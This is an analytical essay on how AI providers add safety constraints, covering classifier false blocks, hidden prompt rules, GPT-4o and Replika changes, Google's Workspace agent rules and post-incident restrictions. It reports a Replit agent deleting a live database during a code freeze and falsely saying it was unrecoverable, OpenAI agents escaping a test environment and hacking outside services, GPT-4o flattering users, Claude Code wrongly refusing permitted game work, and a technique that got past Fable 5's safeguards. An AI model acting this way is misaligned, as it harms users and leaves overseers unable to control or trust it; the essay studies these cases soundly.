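A retirement affects every request, starts on a known date and usually produces an error that names the missing model. Developers can search their code for that name to find what they need to change, yet most of them still migrated late. A new safety constraint is much harder to notice and adapt to, because the model keeps its name and answers most requests as before. Developers can't search their code for a behaviour that nobody wrote down and, judging by Kim's figures, few have tests that would reveal the change.

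Some safety constraints arrive with a replacement model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes with monitoring that checks an agent's work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. A developer who moves an agent to this model also accepts the monitoring, but may test only whether the agent still gives good answers.

Longer notice is riskier for a safety constraint than for an ordinary retirement. Nobody was in danger while the Assistants API stayed open for another year. But if a provider announces that in a year it will stop its agents from sending confidential files, the agents can keep sending them until then, and attackers can learn about the weakness from the announcement. OpenAI's exception for safety concerns makes sense for this reason, but it means that people who depend on the agents may get the least warning about the changes that are hardest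 to detect.

If the wholesaler's provider retired the model behind its mail assistant, the assistant would probably stop working, and someone would call the provider within hours. If the provider instead added a filter that blocked messages containing price lists, order confirmations would still go out, and the company might not learn about the filter until a customer asked about a missing quotation.

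## Hosted AI models whose refusals and manner change

A provider can add such a filter overnight and leave the model's name alone. What customers think of as one model is several parts running together on the provider's computers, and the provider can change each of them separately:

- The weights. Further training can change every answer the model gives.
- The system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's own.
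- The safety classifiers, which check requests and answers and can stop either.
- The routing, which can send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose.

Changing any of them can cause a behavioural break, and even a few extra lines in a prompt can have side effects. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules to the prompts of two small open models. In the worst result, the number of tests a model passed on answering from supplied documents fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Thirty cases is a small test, and large commercial models may be steadier. But customers who don't know that a prompt has changed have no reason to test for side effects.

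Classifiers are hard to track for the same reason. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 tested how often Anthropic's classifier blocked harmless academic questions and warned that the results could go out of date even if the model didn't change.

### False blocks over a long run

In a chat, a false block is a small annoyance, because the person can rephrase the question. An agent may call its model hundreds of times to finish one job, often with nobody watching. Assuming again that the calls are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for Hyrum's law, where p is now the share of harmless calls that a classifier wrongly blocks and n is the number of calls.

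| Calls in a run | Chance of a false block at 0.5% per call | At 0.05% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

For 95% of 200-call runs to finish without a false block, the rate would have to be about 0.026%, or one call in 3,900.

In practice, blocks cluster rather than occurring independently. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, and a passage that triggered a block can do so again while it remains in the conversation. OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account that has sent many risky-looking ones, including requests unrelated to security or biology. At the same average rate of blocks, clustering means that fewer runs hit a block than the table suggests,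 but those that do may hit several.

Text that an agent's user didn't write can also trigger a block. For example, if a supplier forwarded a detailed warning about a new virus, the wholesaler's mail assistant might stop at that message and leave the rest of the inbox unprocessed.

In Anthropic's own apps, most requests that Fable 5's classifiers block go to a less capable Opus model, and the user sees a notice. A program that calls Fable 5 through the API gets no substitute unless its developer has set one up. Without one, the program receives a response with status 200, the web's code for success, and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. If the developer's code checks only for errors, the agent could treat a refusal as a finished answer.

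Most published figures compare one classifier with another and don't give a rate per call. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports Anthropic's statement that the classifiers on its Opus 5 model trigger 85% less often than earlier ones. On FrontierBench, a set of demanding work tasks, the figure fell from 42% to 5%. If those are shares of tasks, and a task takes 200 calls, even the 42% works out to about 0.27% per call, which a chat user would hardly notice.

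Diverting a request harms the user less than refusing it, but the user still gets a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, another test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

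### Why Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their cyber safeguards

OpenAI tightened its safeguards in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate a cyberattack, but chose to be cautious. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. It also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

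*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, and that developers had reported dozens of false positives. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead runs a slower check and lets the user decide whether to retry on a faster, less capable model.

Anthropic had new cyber safeguards in place by April. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that git, a common programming tool, runs automatically. The response was a message about a breach of Anthropic's usage policy.

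Such mistakes are partly deliberate. Anthropic points out that defenders scan their own code for weaknesses and that attackers would start with the same scan. Often only the person's identity and authority distinguish the two, and a classifier can't detect either. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber work into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. It also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This margin catches more dangerous requests that look innocent and slightly reduces what people can gain by tricking the classifier.

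Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The company knew this would frustrate users, but it wanted to release the model's other abilities. The margin soon grew even larger, after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the safeguards and the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

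Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the technique had given attackers nothing new. The company still trained another classifier to guard against this minor risk. It stops the technique in over 99% of cases but blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The alternative may have been a longer suspension, which would have disrupted customers' work far more.

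The company has since loosened several limits. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it could not yet reliably distinguish medical research from work on biological weapons. In August, a better classifier reduced these blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Waiting for that classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Starting strict and loosening later also means that nobody can have built anything on an ability the model never had, an advantage Anthropic doesn't mention. But this doesn't help people who move from an older model that answered their questions.

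Opus 5 kept most of Fable 5's cyber limits, but Anthropic let it look for weaknesses in source code. SecurityWeek reported that it still blocked scans of compiled programs (binaries). This policy is more useful to companies that can supply their own source code than to people who study software whose source they don't have, and thezvi noted that it favours firms that publish only binaries.

### Verified access

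Both companies offer looser limits to people who prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
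| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live photograph. Most members must let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse. These demands are reasonable for a programme that relaxes protections against cyberattacks, but some of them also constrain agents. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. A security team whose agent has used such a key for a year must change how the agent logs in.

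Indirect users also get access to the programme late. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a customer who used Claude through the coding tool Cursor found that most prompts were blocked. Anthropic told the customer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application process. Cursor said it was working on one and would offer it to large companies first. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms, but the platform has to supply a link.

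OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Managed workspaces can't extend their access to customers, and approved users are still subject to other safeguards. Anthropic also warns approved users to expect some false blocks.

Verification works best for people whose job is security. Anthropic says that ordinary developers don't need verification, but its new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more of their work. The wholesaler does no security work and would have little to put on the verification form, so the only real remedy for customers like it is a more accurate classifier.

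### Rules that users discovered for themselves

Around 27 October 2026, some people who build games with Claude Code began to get refusals. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reproduced a new instruction to the model that a YouTuber had found. The instruction was to build original games and games in a familiar genre, but not "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under another name. Anthropic sent it from its own servers, and users had no setting to turn it off.

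Anthropic's Addy Osmani confirmed on 30 October that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 because copying someone else's game breaks its usage policy. In the same statement, printed in Leong's *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (2026), he asked people to report wrongful refusals. The policy wasn't new, and game makers had a real grievance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* describes scammers who threatened to turn developers' demos into complete games before the developers could.

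The best-documented complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations, who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, found no mention of the rule in Claude Code's changelog. Anthropic's support bot told the owner there were no exceptions, and the owner asked for a way to verify professionals. Another developer replied that such work is no different from any other copy unless the rights holder commissioned it. The objection is fair, because buying a wargame doesn't give the buyer the right to reproduce it.

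Claude Code had kept working on the wargames after the rule was reportedly introduced. It began refusing when the owner asked whether the rule affected these projects, and it kept refusing in new sessions. One commenter suspected that the project's saved notes now contained the refusal. If so, withdrawing the rule might not end the refusals in projects where they had already begun.

On 5 November, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported that Anthropic had changed the rule so that Claude now offers an original game in the same genre when someone asks for a copy. Osmani acknowledged that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built." Protest led Anthropic to allow harmless game projects again within about nine days, but the ban on copying stayed. The change probably doesn't help Conflict Simulations, whose clients want a particular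 game.

At the same time, users complained about refusals to help with reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program works. *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* (Blake, 2026) lists refusals to analyse Windows crash reports and to remove unwanted software from smart televisions. Constantin reports that the cyber safeguards flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game. Anthropic has not confirmed that the game rule caused any of this. The company's existing limits on examining compiled programs are at least as likely an explanation, but without a list of changes, users had no good way to tell which was responsible.

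Fable 5 had a more serious case of hidden limits in June. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted the model's help with developing advanced language models through safeguards that users couldn't see. Anthropic first defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. It later made the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, but blocked requests can now go to an Opus model with a notice. Hiding a limit makes it harder for rule-breakers to work around, but an honest developer who runs into it could spend days looking for a fault in their own code.

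### Replika and GPT-4o

People who use a model for companionship can lose more from a change than a developer whose request is refused. The earliest large example is Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka removed erotic role-play from the app the same month.

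De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* and found that many users felt their companion had become somebody else. The stronger that feeling, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In March 2023, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. This returned a mostly harmless feature to consenting adults, but it also brought back some of the risk, because a user's join date doesn't show whether they are vulnerable.

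OpenAI's GPT-4o went through several reversals. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the version in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and endorse poor decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had given users' thumbs-up ratings more influence in training, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but trials with users looked good. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced it in advance. Protest got the harmful behaviour removed quickly, before many people could come to depend on the model's new manner.

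On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested at once, some because they had used GPT-4o for creative work and others because they missed its warmth. Within about a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to restore it for paying customers. Restoring the model brought back its risks along with its benefits, since a warm and agreeable model that can help someone write a story can also encourage a person who is losing touch with reality.

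In September, OpenAI began sending sensitive and emotional messages to a more cautious model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users noticed the change of tone and complained, partly because the switch also affected conversations they considered harmless. OpenAI kept the routing and said that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. Routing was a narrower constraint than removing GPT-4o, since most conversations could keep GPT-4o's manner, but like any classifier, the router made mistakes.

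OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then it had added ways to adjust the tone of newer models, so people who had wanted only a warmer style had an alternative.

The 0.1% figure makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. Most users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. The people who still picked it every day probably included those most attached to it, and the figure doesn't measure how many relied on it in a harmful way.

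## Google's new rules for agents that read Gmail and Drive

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it ran the model. Google can constrain even agents that other companies build and run, because it runs the mailboxes and files that many of them work on. On 24 November 2026 it announced that from 1 February 2027 AI agents must use Google's own tools to reach Workspace, its set of office services, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Docs and the file store Drive. Google's *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) reports 4 billion users and 13 million organisations for Workspace.

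### How agents reached the data before

Until now, agents have used the same REST APIs as other programs, sending one request to a web address for each operation, such as fetching a message or creating a draft. These APIs suit programs whose steps a developer has fixed in advance. For example, a backup program that copies new mail every night makes the same kinds of request each time, so its developer can test them all before release.

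Programs usually get permission through OAuth, a standard way to give them access without handing over a password. The user approves the program once, on a screen that lists what it may do, and Google issues a token that the program sends with each request. Someone who approves a backup program has a fair idea of what it will do. An agent gets the same kind of token, but its actions depend on the model and on the text it reads, which may include instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. Once a user has let an agent read and send mail, it is allowed to send any message to anyone.

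### MCP and its late authorisation scheme

Google's replacement uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Before MCP, developers typically wrote a separate connector for each service they wanted an agent to use. An MCP server sits between the agent and the service, and it gives the agent a list of tools and describes each one. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, and the server carries out the request.

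Such a server can be an enforcement point, a place where someone can apply a rule because all relevant actions pass through it. But the first version of MCP had no authorisation scheme, so servers had no standard way to check who was calling and what they were allowed to do. Developers had to create their own check or go without one. A revision in March 2025 added a scheme based on OAuth, and another in June required agents to name the server they wanted a token for, to make it harder for a malicious server to use the token elsewhere.

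Both revisions left authorisation optional, so servers without it kept working. Astrix Security, a company that sells protection for agents, examined about 5,200 open-source servers in 2025 and found that only 8.5% used OAuth. That count is more than a year old, and it makes adoption look worse than it was because the scheme isn't meant for servers that run on the user's own computer. Even so, optional authorisation has the same weakness as Java's Security Manager, and Google is avoiding that weakness by making its servers compulsory.

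### What Google announced

Google took a first step on 1 May 2026, when it opened a preview of its MCP servers and set new quotas (limits on the number of requests) for newly created projects. Google's *New* (2026) said that agents working at scale brought risks such as "API abuse and unintended large-scale data egress" (data leaving in bulk by mistake). It promised owners of existing projects at least 60 days' notice of any change, and Google's developer documentation promised 90 days' notice before the company charged for heavy use. Neither document said that agents would have to use the new servers.

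That requirement came in November. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes two ways to give agents access: MCP servers that Google hosts and a command-line tool for agents that work in a terminal. Both include user confirmations, logs of the agent's actions, and administrator controls.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | Preview of the MCP servers, and new quotas for new projects |
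| 24 November 2026 | Servers and command-line tool open to all customers, with a new contract |
| 1 February 2027 | Agents must use them, and agents' direct REST calls get only the lowest quota |
| 1 April 2027 | Billing starts for heavy use |

The new contract is the Workspace AI Tools Addendum. Its main clause, quoted in Smith's *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026), covers any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" or another service using an AI model. Developers may not disguise an agent to avoid the rule. If they break it, Google can restrict the tool's access or suspend their account.

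gabrielanhaia (2026), in *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1*, quotes Google as writing that "technical enforcement begins" on 1 February. The enforcement is milder than that sounds. An agent that calls the REST APIs directly will still get answers, but only at the rate of the lowest tier, called Standard, whatever its developer has paid for. This makes it harder to copy out a whole company's mail. It would have done nothing about the wholesaler's price list, which went out in a single message.

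The confirmations are meant to prevent that kind of accident. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Google requires the user to confirm before an agent sends an email, changes who can see a Drive file or edits in bulk. GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に、Googleがメール送信や共有変更に人の確認を挟む仕組みを一般提供* (2026) reports that organisations' data-loss rules, which check outgoing material for confidential content, will also apply to agents. Such a rule might catch a price list that a clerk would approve without reading.

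The Addendum also requires developers to delete Workspace data when a user disconnects, and bars them from training or evaluating AI models on it. Google can also set a 30-day limit on how long developers keep derived data, such as a searchable index of someone's inbox or a profile of the user. Smith expects this to affect assistants with a long memory most, because they would have to rebuild the index every month or give it up. If reading each conversation takes one request, rebuilding an index of 50,000 conversations would take ten days at the free allowance of 5,000 MCP requests a day, and rebuilding four such indexes would take 40 days.

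### What stops working

Smith compared the MCP servers with the REST APIs two days after the announcement. The servers for Docs, Slides and Tasks could do nearly everything that the older interfaces could. The others had gaps:

| Service | What an agent could do through MCP | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search and read mail, create drafts, apply labels | Sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts, except for partners; downloading attachments; alerts about new mail |
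| Drive | Search, read, create and copy files | Moving, renaming, sharing and deleting files |
| Calendar | Read and manage events, answer invitations | Creating and sharing calendars |
| Sheets | Read and edit cells, make charts | Creating a spreadsheet (the Drive server can do this) |
| Chat | Read, search and send messages | Managing group spaces |

An agent could therefore write a report but could not put it in the right folder or share it. If a user asked for changes to a drafted email, the agent had to create a second draft and leave the first one in the mailbox.

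Part of the Gmail row was out of date within a day. On 27 November, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that the server's documentation now covered sending, replying and forwarding, along with four other mailbox tools, so the claim that Google's Gmail server can't send email is no longer right. Smith had quoted Google's statement that the sending tools "require partner access and aren't generally available", and Google had not explained who could become a partner. Kowalski advises developers to check which permissions their program needs and how the tools count towards the free quota, which suggests that the new tools are open to ordinary developers. It is less clear whether agents can now edit a draft.

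Other gaps probably remain. Parekh reported on 1 December that Google had told The Information it was still working to bring the servers up to the level of the older APIs. The lack of new-mail alerts could matter more than it seems, because without them an agent has to keep checking for new mail. Checking once a minute takes 1,440 requests a day, so the free allowance covers three inboxes. Checking every five minutes would extend it to 17, which is fine for newsletters but slow when a customer is waiting on the phone.

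The complaints reported in the press show that the change affects some users more than others. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* describes a backlash from business customers and developers, and Parekh recounts three of the cases. Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, uses one agent to find urgent messages and another to draft replies. The public server could already search, label and draft, so McKenty could probably keep working this way once the makers of those agents had switched to it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has built agents that create documents and forward travel receipts. Creating documents was still allowed, but Google reserved forwarding for partners until at least 26 November. The firm's Guido Appenzeller wrote that it might have to leave Gmail.

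Peter Liu's company, Compound, brings customers' calendar data into a platform for financial agents. The Calendar server can supply events, but Liu still has to rebuild the connector. This is ordinary migration work, like most of the work that followed the retirement of AI models, and Compound's customers won't notice it.

An agent that moves to MCP also gets different results. Google says the MCP tools return summaries instead of raw data, which makes agents cheaper to run. An agent that copied an exact order number out of an email may now depend on whether the summary includes it. Google also describes it as an advantage that agents will pick up improvements automatically if they look up the list of tools each time they run. These agents will pick up new restrictions the same way, and there is no version number they can pin to avoid them.

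### Telling agents from ordinary programs

Google has exempted programs that don't involve AI. Smith's examples include a nightly backup, a program that copies customer records, and a script with fixed steps. To apply the rule, Google has to know which programs are agents. A REST request identifies the program and the user, but not whether the program is an agent. A request to fetch a message looks the same whether a model generated it or a programmer wrote it into the code.

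Google initially relies on developers to declare which programs are for AI, by ticking a box when they register a program that uses OAuth. Honest developers who tick it accept the confirmations, the data limits and possibly the charges. A careless or malicious developer can leave it blank and keep the old access until Google finds out. At first, then, the rule will constrain the agents least likely to need it, although a false declaration gives Google clear grounds for cutting off a program later.

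Google could also try to detect agents by their behaviour, such as an irregular order of requests, but this would block some ordinary programs by mistake. Google has not published a detection method or an error rate. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 programs registered as ordinary are really agents, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 450 agents and 95 ordinary programs, so about one flag in six would be a mistake. A wrongly flagged backup program could fall behind for weeks without anyone noticing until they needed the backup.

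Many programs are also hard to classify even when you know exactly how they work. A script might follow fixed steps and use a model only to summarise what it finds. Smith thinks the definition plausibly covers a personal script that feeds someone's inbox to a language model, and notes that Google hasn't addressed hobby projects. A coding agent might write an ordinary script that then runs every night without the agent. The clause about tools "driven by" an agent covers a script that an agent starts, but it is doubtful whether it covers one that an agent only wrote.

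Some companies can use the exemption to keep sending routine email automatically without weakening the constraint. If the wholesaler uses Gmail, a person will have to approve every message its mail assistant sends, and the overnight order confirmations will wait in a queue again. A fixed program could send these without a model, by filling in a template from the order system and using the REST API under its own registration. It couldn't decide to attach a price list. The company would have to pay somebody to write the program, but the agent would then handle only the messages that require judgement, which are also the ones worth checking.

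### Notice, charges and Google's own agents

Developers had 69 days between the announcement and the February deadline, including Christmas and New Year, which is slightly more than the 60 days Google promised in May. Billing starts 128 days after the announcement, more than the promised 90. Google also emailed everyone with an active Workspace developer project, according to *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP* (Lane, 2026). If developers respond as they did to retired models, nearly nine in ten will still move late.

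The short notice is harder to defend because Google hadn't finished the replacements. Unlike Java's maintainers, Google set the deadline first and is adding the missing tools as the date approaches. A developer whose agent sends mail had at most 66 days to switch after the new function appeared in the documentation. Developers whose agents move files in Drive may still be waiting for a replacement.

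The charges look less serious than the headlines about them. The paid tier costs $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, before discounts for large customers. A company whose agent makes 20 requests a day for each of 10,000 users would pay $20 to $100 a day, or at most 30 cents per user per month. Google told The Information that more than 99% of active developers who use agents with Workspace would stay within the free tier. But the remaining developers, fewer than 1%, may well serve most of the users.

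Developers have one fair complaint about the price. In May, Google planned to charge only for usage above the standard daily limit, but under the November terms, a project on the paid tier pays from its first MCP request. The difference is at most $2.50 a day for a project just over the 5,000 limit, but a developer who budgeted on the May terms would have underestimated the cost.

The suspicion that Google is favouring its own agents is more serious, and regulators raised a similar one about its plan to remove third-party cookies. Liu believes Google wants everyone on MCP so that it can limit what their agents do. McKenty worries that Google's agents will end up with privileges no other agents have. A Google spokesperson said its own agents, including the Gemini agent for businesses, are subject to the same rules. Even under the same rules, Google has an advantage, because the money its agent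 pays for requests stays within Google and only Google knows which missing function will arrive next.

Partner access gave rivals a more concrete reason for concern. Anthropic's Workspace connector was advertised as able to send and forward email and move files, which the public servers couldn't do. An independent developer whose users had granted the same permissions could only create drafts. Google may have had a safety reason, since it can vet a few partners more closely than thousands of small developers. But it hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't check whether it chose partners for their safety or their size.

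Google's spokesperson said the change was part of efforts "to safeguard user data and protect our infrastructure from automated misuse." The change is well justified in several ways. A single approval on a permission screen, perhaps given years ago, is a poor control over a program that decides for itself what to do. Logs that separate an agent's actions from its user's would help a company find out which of them sent a price list, and administrators can't set a policy for agents they can't tell apart from backup programs. Requiring all agents to use the new route also avoids repeating MCP's decision to make authorisation optional.

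The benefit of the confirmations is less certain, because office workers may tire of them, as users of coding agents did. Google could reduce this risk by asking only about unusual recipients or confidential attachments, but its announced rule applies to every email an agent sends.

Some of the Addendum's other terms have little to do with safety. One forbids developers to use Workspace data to build a competing product, which protects Google's business rather than its users' mail. Because Google put this ban in the same contract as the safety rules, developers can't accept the confirmations and logs without also accepting the commercial terms. That gives them a reason to resist the whole contract, including parts many might otherwise have accepted.

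As of early December 2026, the rules are still weeks from taking effect, so there is no data on how many agents they break or how many leaks they prevent. It is also not yet known whether Google will keep to the February date.

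## Restrictions added after an agent caused damage: Replit, Amazon and OpenAI

Google announced its Workspace rules more than two months in advance. Other companies have added constraints in a hurry after an agent did damage. An accident provides evidence that a constraint is needed, which is usually missing, and this might make the people who lose by the constraint more willing to accept it. Incidents at Replit, Amazon and OpenAI between July 2025 and September 2026 offer some evidence on whether it does, and on who bears the burden.

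### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build and publish apps by telling a coding agent what they want. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database, the live one behind the published app, of Jason Lemkin of the company SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). The app was only a demonstration, but the deleted data was real, and heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* puts the loss at about 100 hours of work.

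The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent that could test a change could also delete a customer's records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". In a post reproduced by The Stack, he wrote that staff had worked through the weekend to start separating test databases from live ones automatically. Replit also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and developed a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent but the agent can't make any, so the freeze Lemkin wanted no longer depends on the agent obeying an instruction.

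These changes met little protest, probably because they took away little that anyone used. The agent could still change or delete anything in the test database, where most building happens. Hardly anyone can have relied on the agent erasing live records without being asked. The planning mode was optional, and better restoration took nothing away from users. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit applied the separation of test and live databases to all new apps. These had no existing workflows to disrupt.

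The restriction also made more work for developers, who had to move database changes into production by hand. Replit has run development and production databases on different infrastructure since December 2025 and warns that they differ in storage limits and in how they handle connections. An app can therefore work in testing but fail once published. Professional programmers are used to this, but it may surprise someone who chose Replit to avoid such details.

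Replit paid for part of the accident too. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

### Amazon's sign-off rule

Amazon and its employees disagree about AI's role in its outages. In mid-December 2025, a cost calculator for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was down for 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt the environment the calculator ran in. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that the engineer working with it had broader permissions. Amazon blamed user error and called the event "extremely limited", since it affected one service in part of mainland China. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* mentions a second December outage, which apparently affected nothing visible to AWS customers.

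The larger failure came in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not buy anything or look up prices. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's technology, then asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional.

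The briefing note for that meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among several factors. It also said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

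Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon also said publicly that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. These accounts overlap, because an agent's bad advice can lead an engineer to make a mistake that weak controls then make worse. But the public evidence doesn't establish that AI caused the six-hour outage.

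Under the briefing note, a more senior engineer must sign off any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer. This rule probably would not have prevented the incidents whose details are public. In December, Amazon already had a stricter rule for Kiro, but one engineer's permissions allowed the agent to bypass it. In the wiki case, if Amazon is right that AI wrote none of the code, the change might not have counted as AI-assisted at all. Like Google, Amazon also has trouble telling which work involved AI, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention it.

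No public data shows how much the rule slows work down, but a rough estimate shows how it could. Suppose a senior engineer reviews three AI-assisted changes a day from each of six colleagues. At 15 minutes per review, that takes four and a half hours a day. If the engineer hurries, the reviews become a formality, as they did for many users of coding agents.

Amazon had also laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, according to PC Gamer, which cites the Financial Times and argues that sign-off adds work for a greatly reduced team. Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* reports earlier complaints from engineers that the job cuts left them with more urgent incidents every day. Those complaints suggest that engineers had little spare time for the new rule, though not that they opposed it. Amazon had also been pushing its engineers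 to use AI tools, so the people who now had to wait for approval, or give it, had not necessarily chosen to depend on those tools.

### OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's research

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July. It later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

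OpenAI itself had come to depend on agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, it had used less agent work than human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customers' prices. Fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where colleagues helped with failed experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

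OpenAI's training relied on similar freedoms. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. To learn coding or research tasks, it has to run code and use tools. After the attack, OpenAI shut down the service that ran this code, and brought it back with restrictions. It stopped other work for longer:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | When it resumed |
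|---|---|---|
| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Late July | After two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | By 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |
| RL training and internal use of the most advanced models | September, after a second escape | 1 October, after 11 days |

The new limits covered far more than the evaluation that went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), any work that runs code written by a model now needs stronger isolation from other systems, and riskier work needs more barriers between it and the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading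 model before Astra. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it checks, so a team with a fixed amount of computing would do about a sixth less of that work (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%). OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune that investigating the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million in computing alone.

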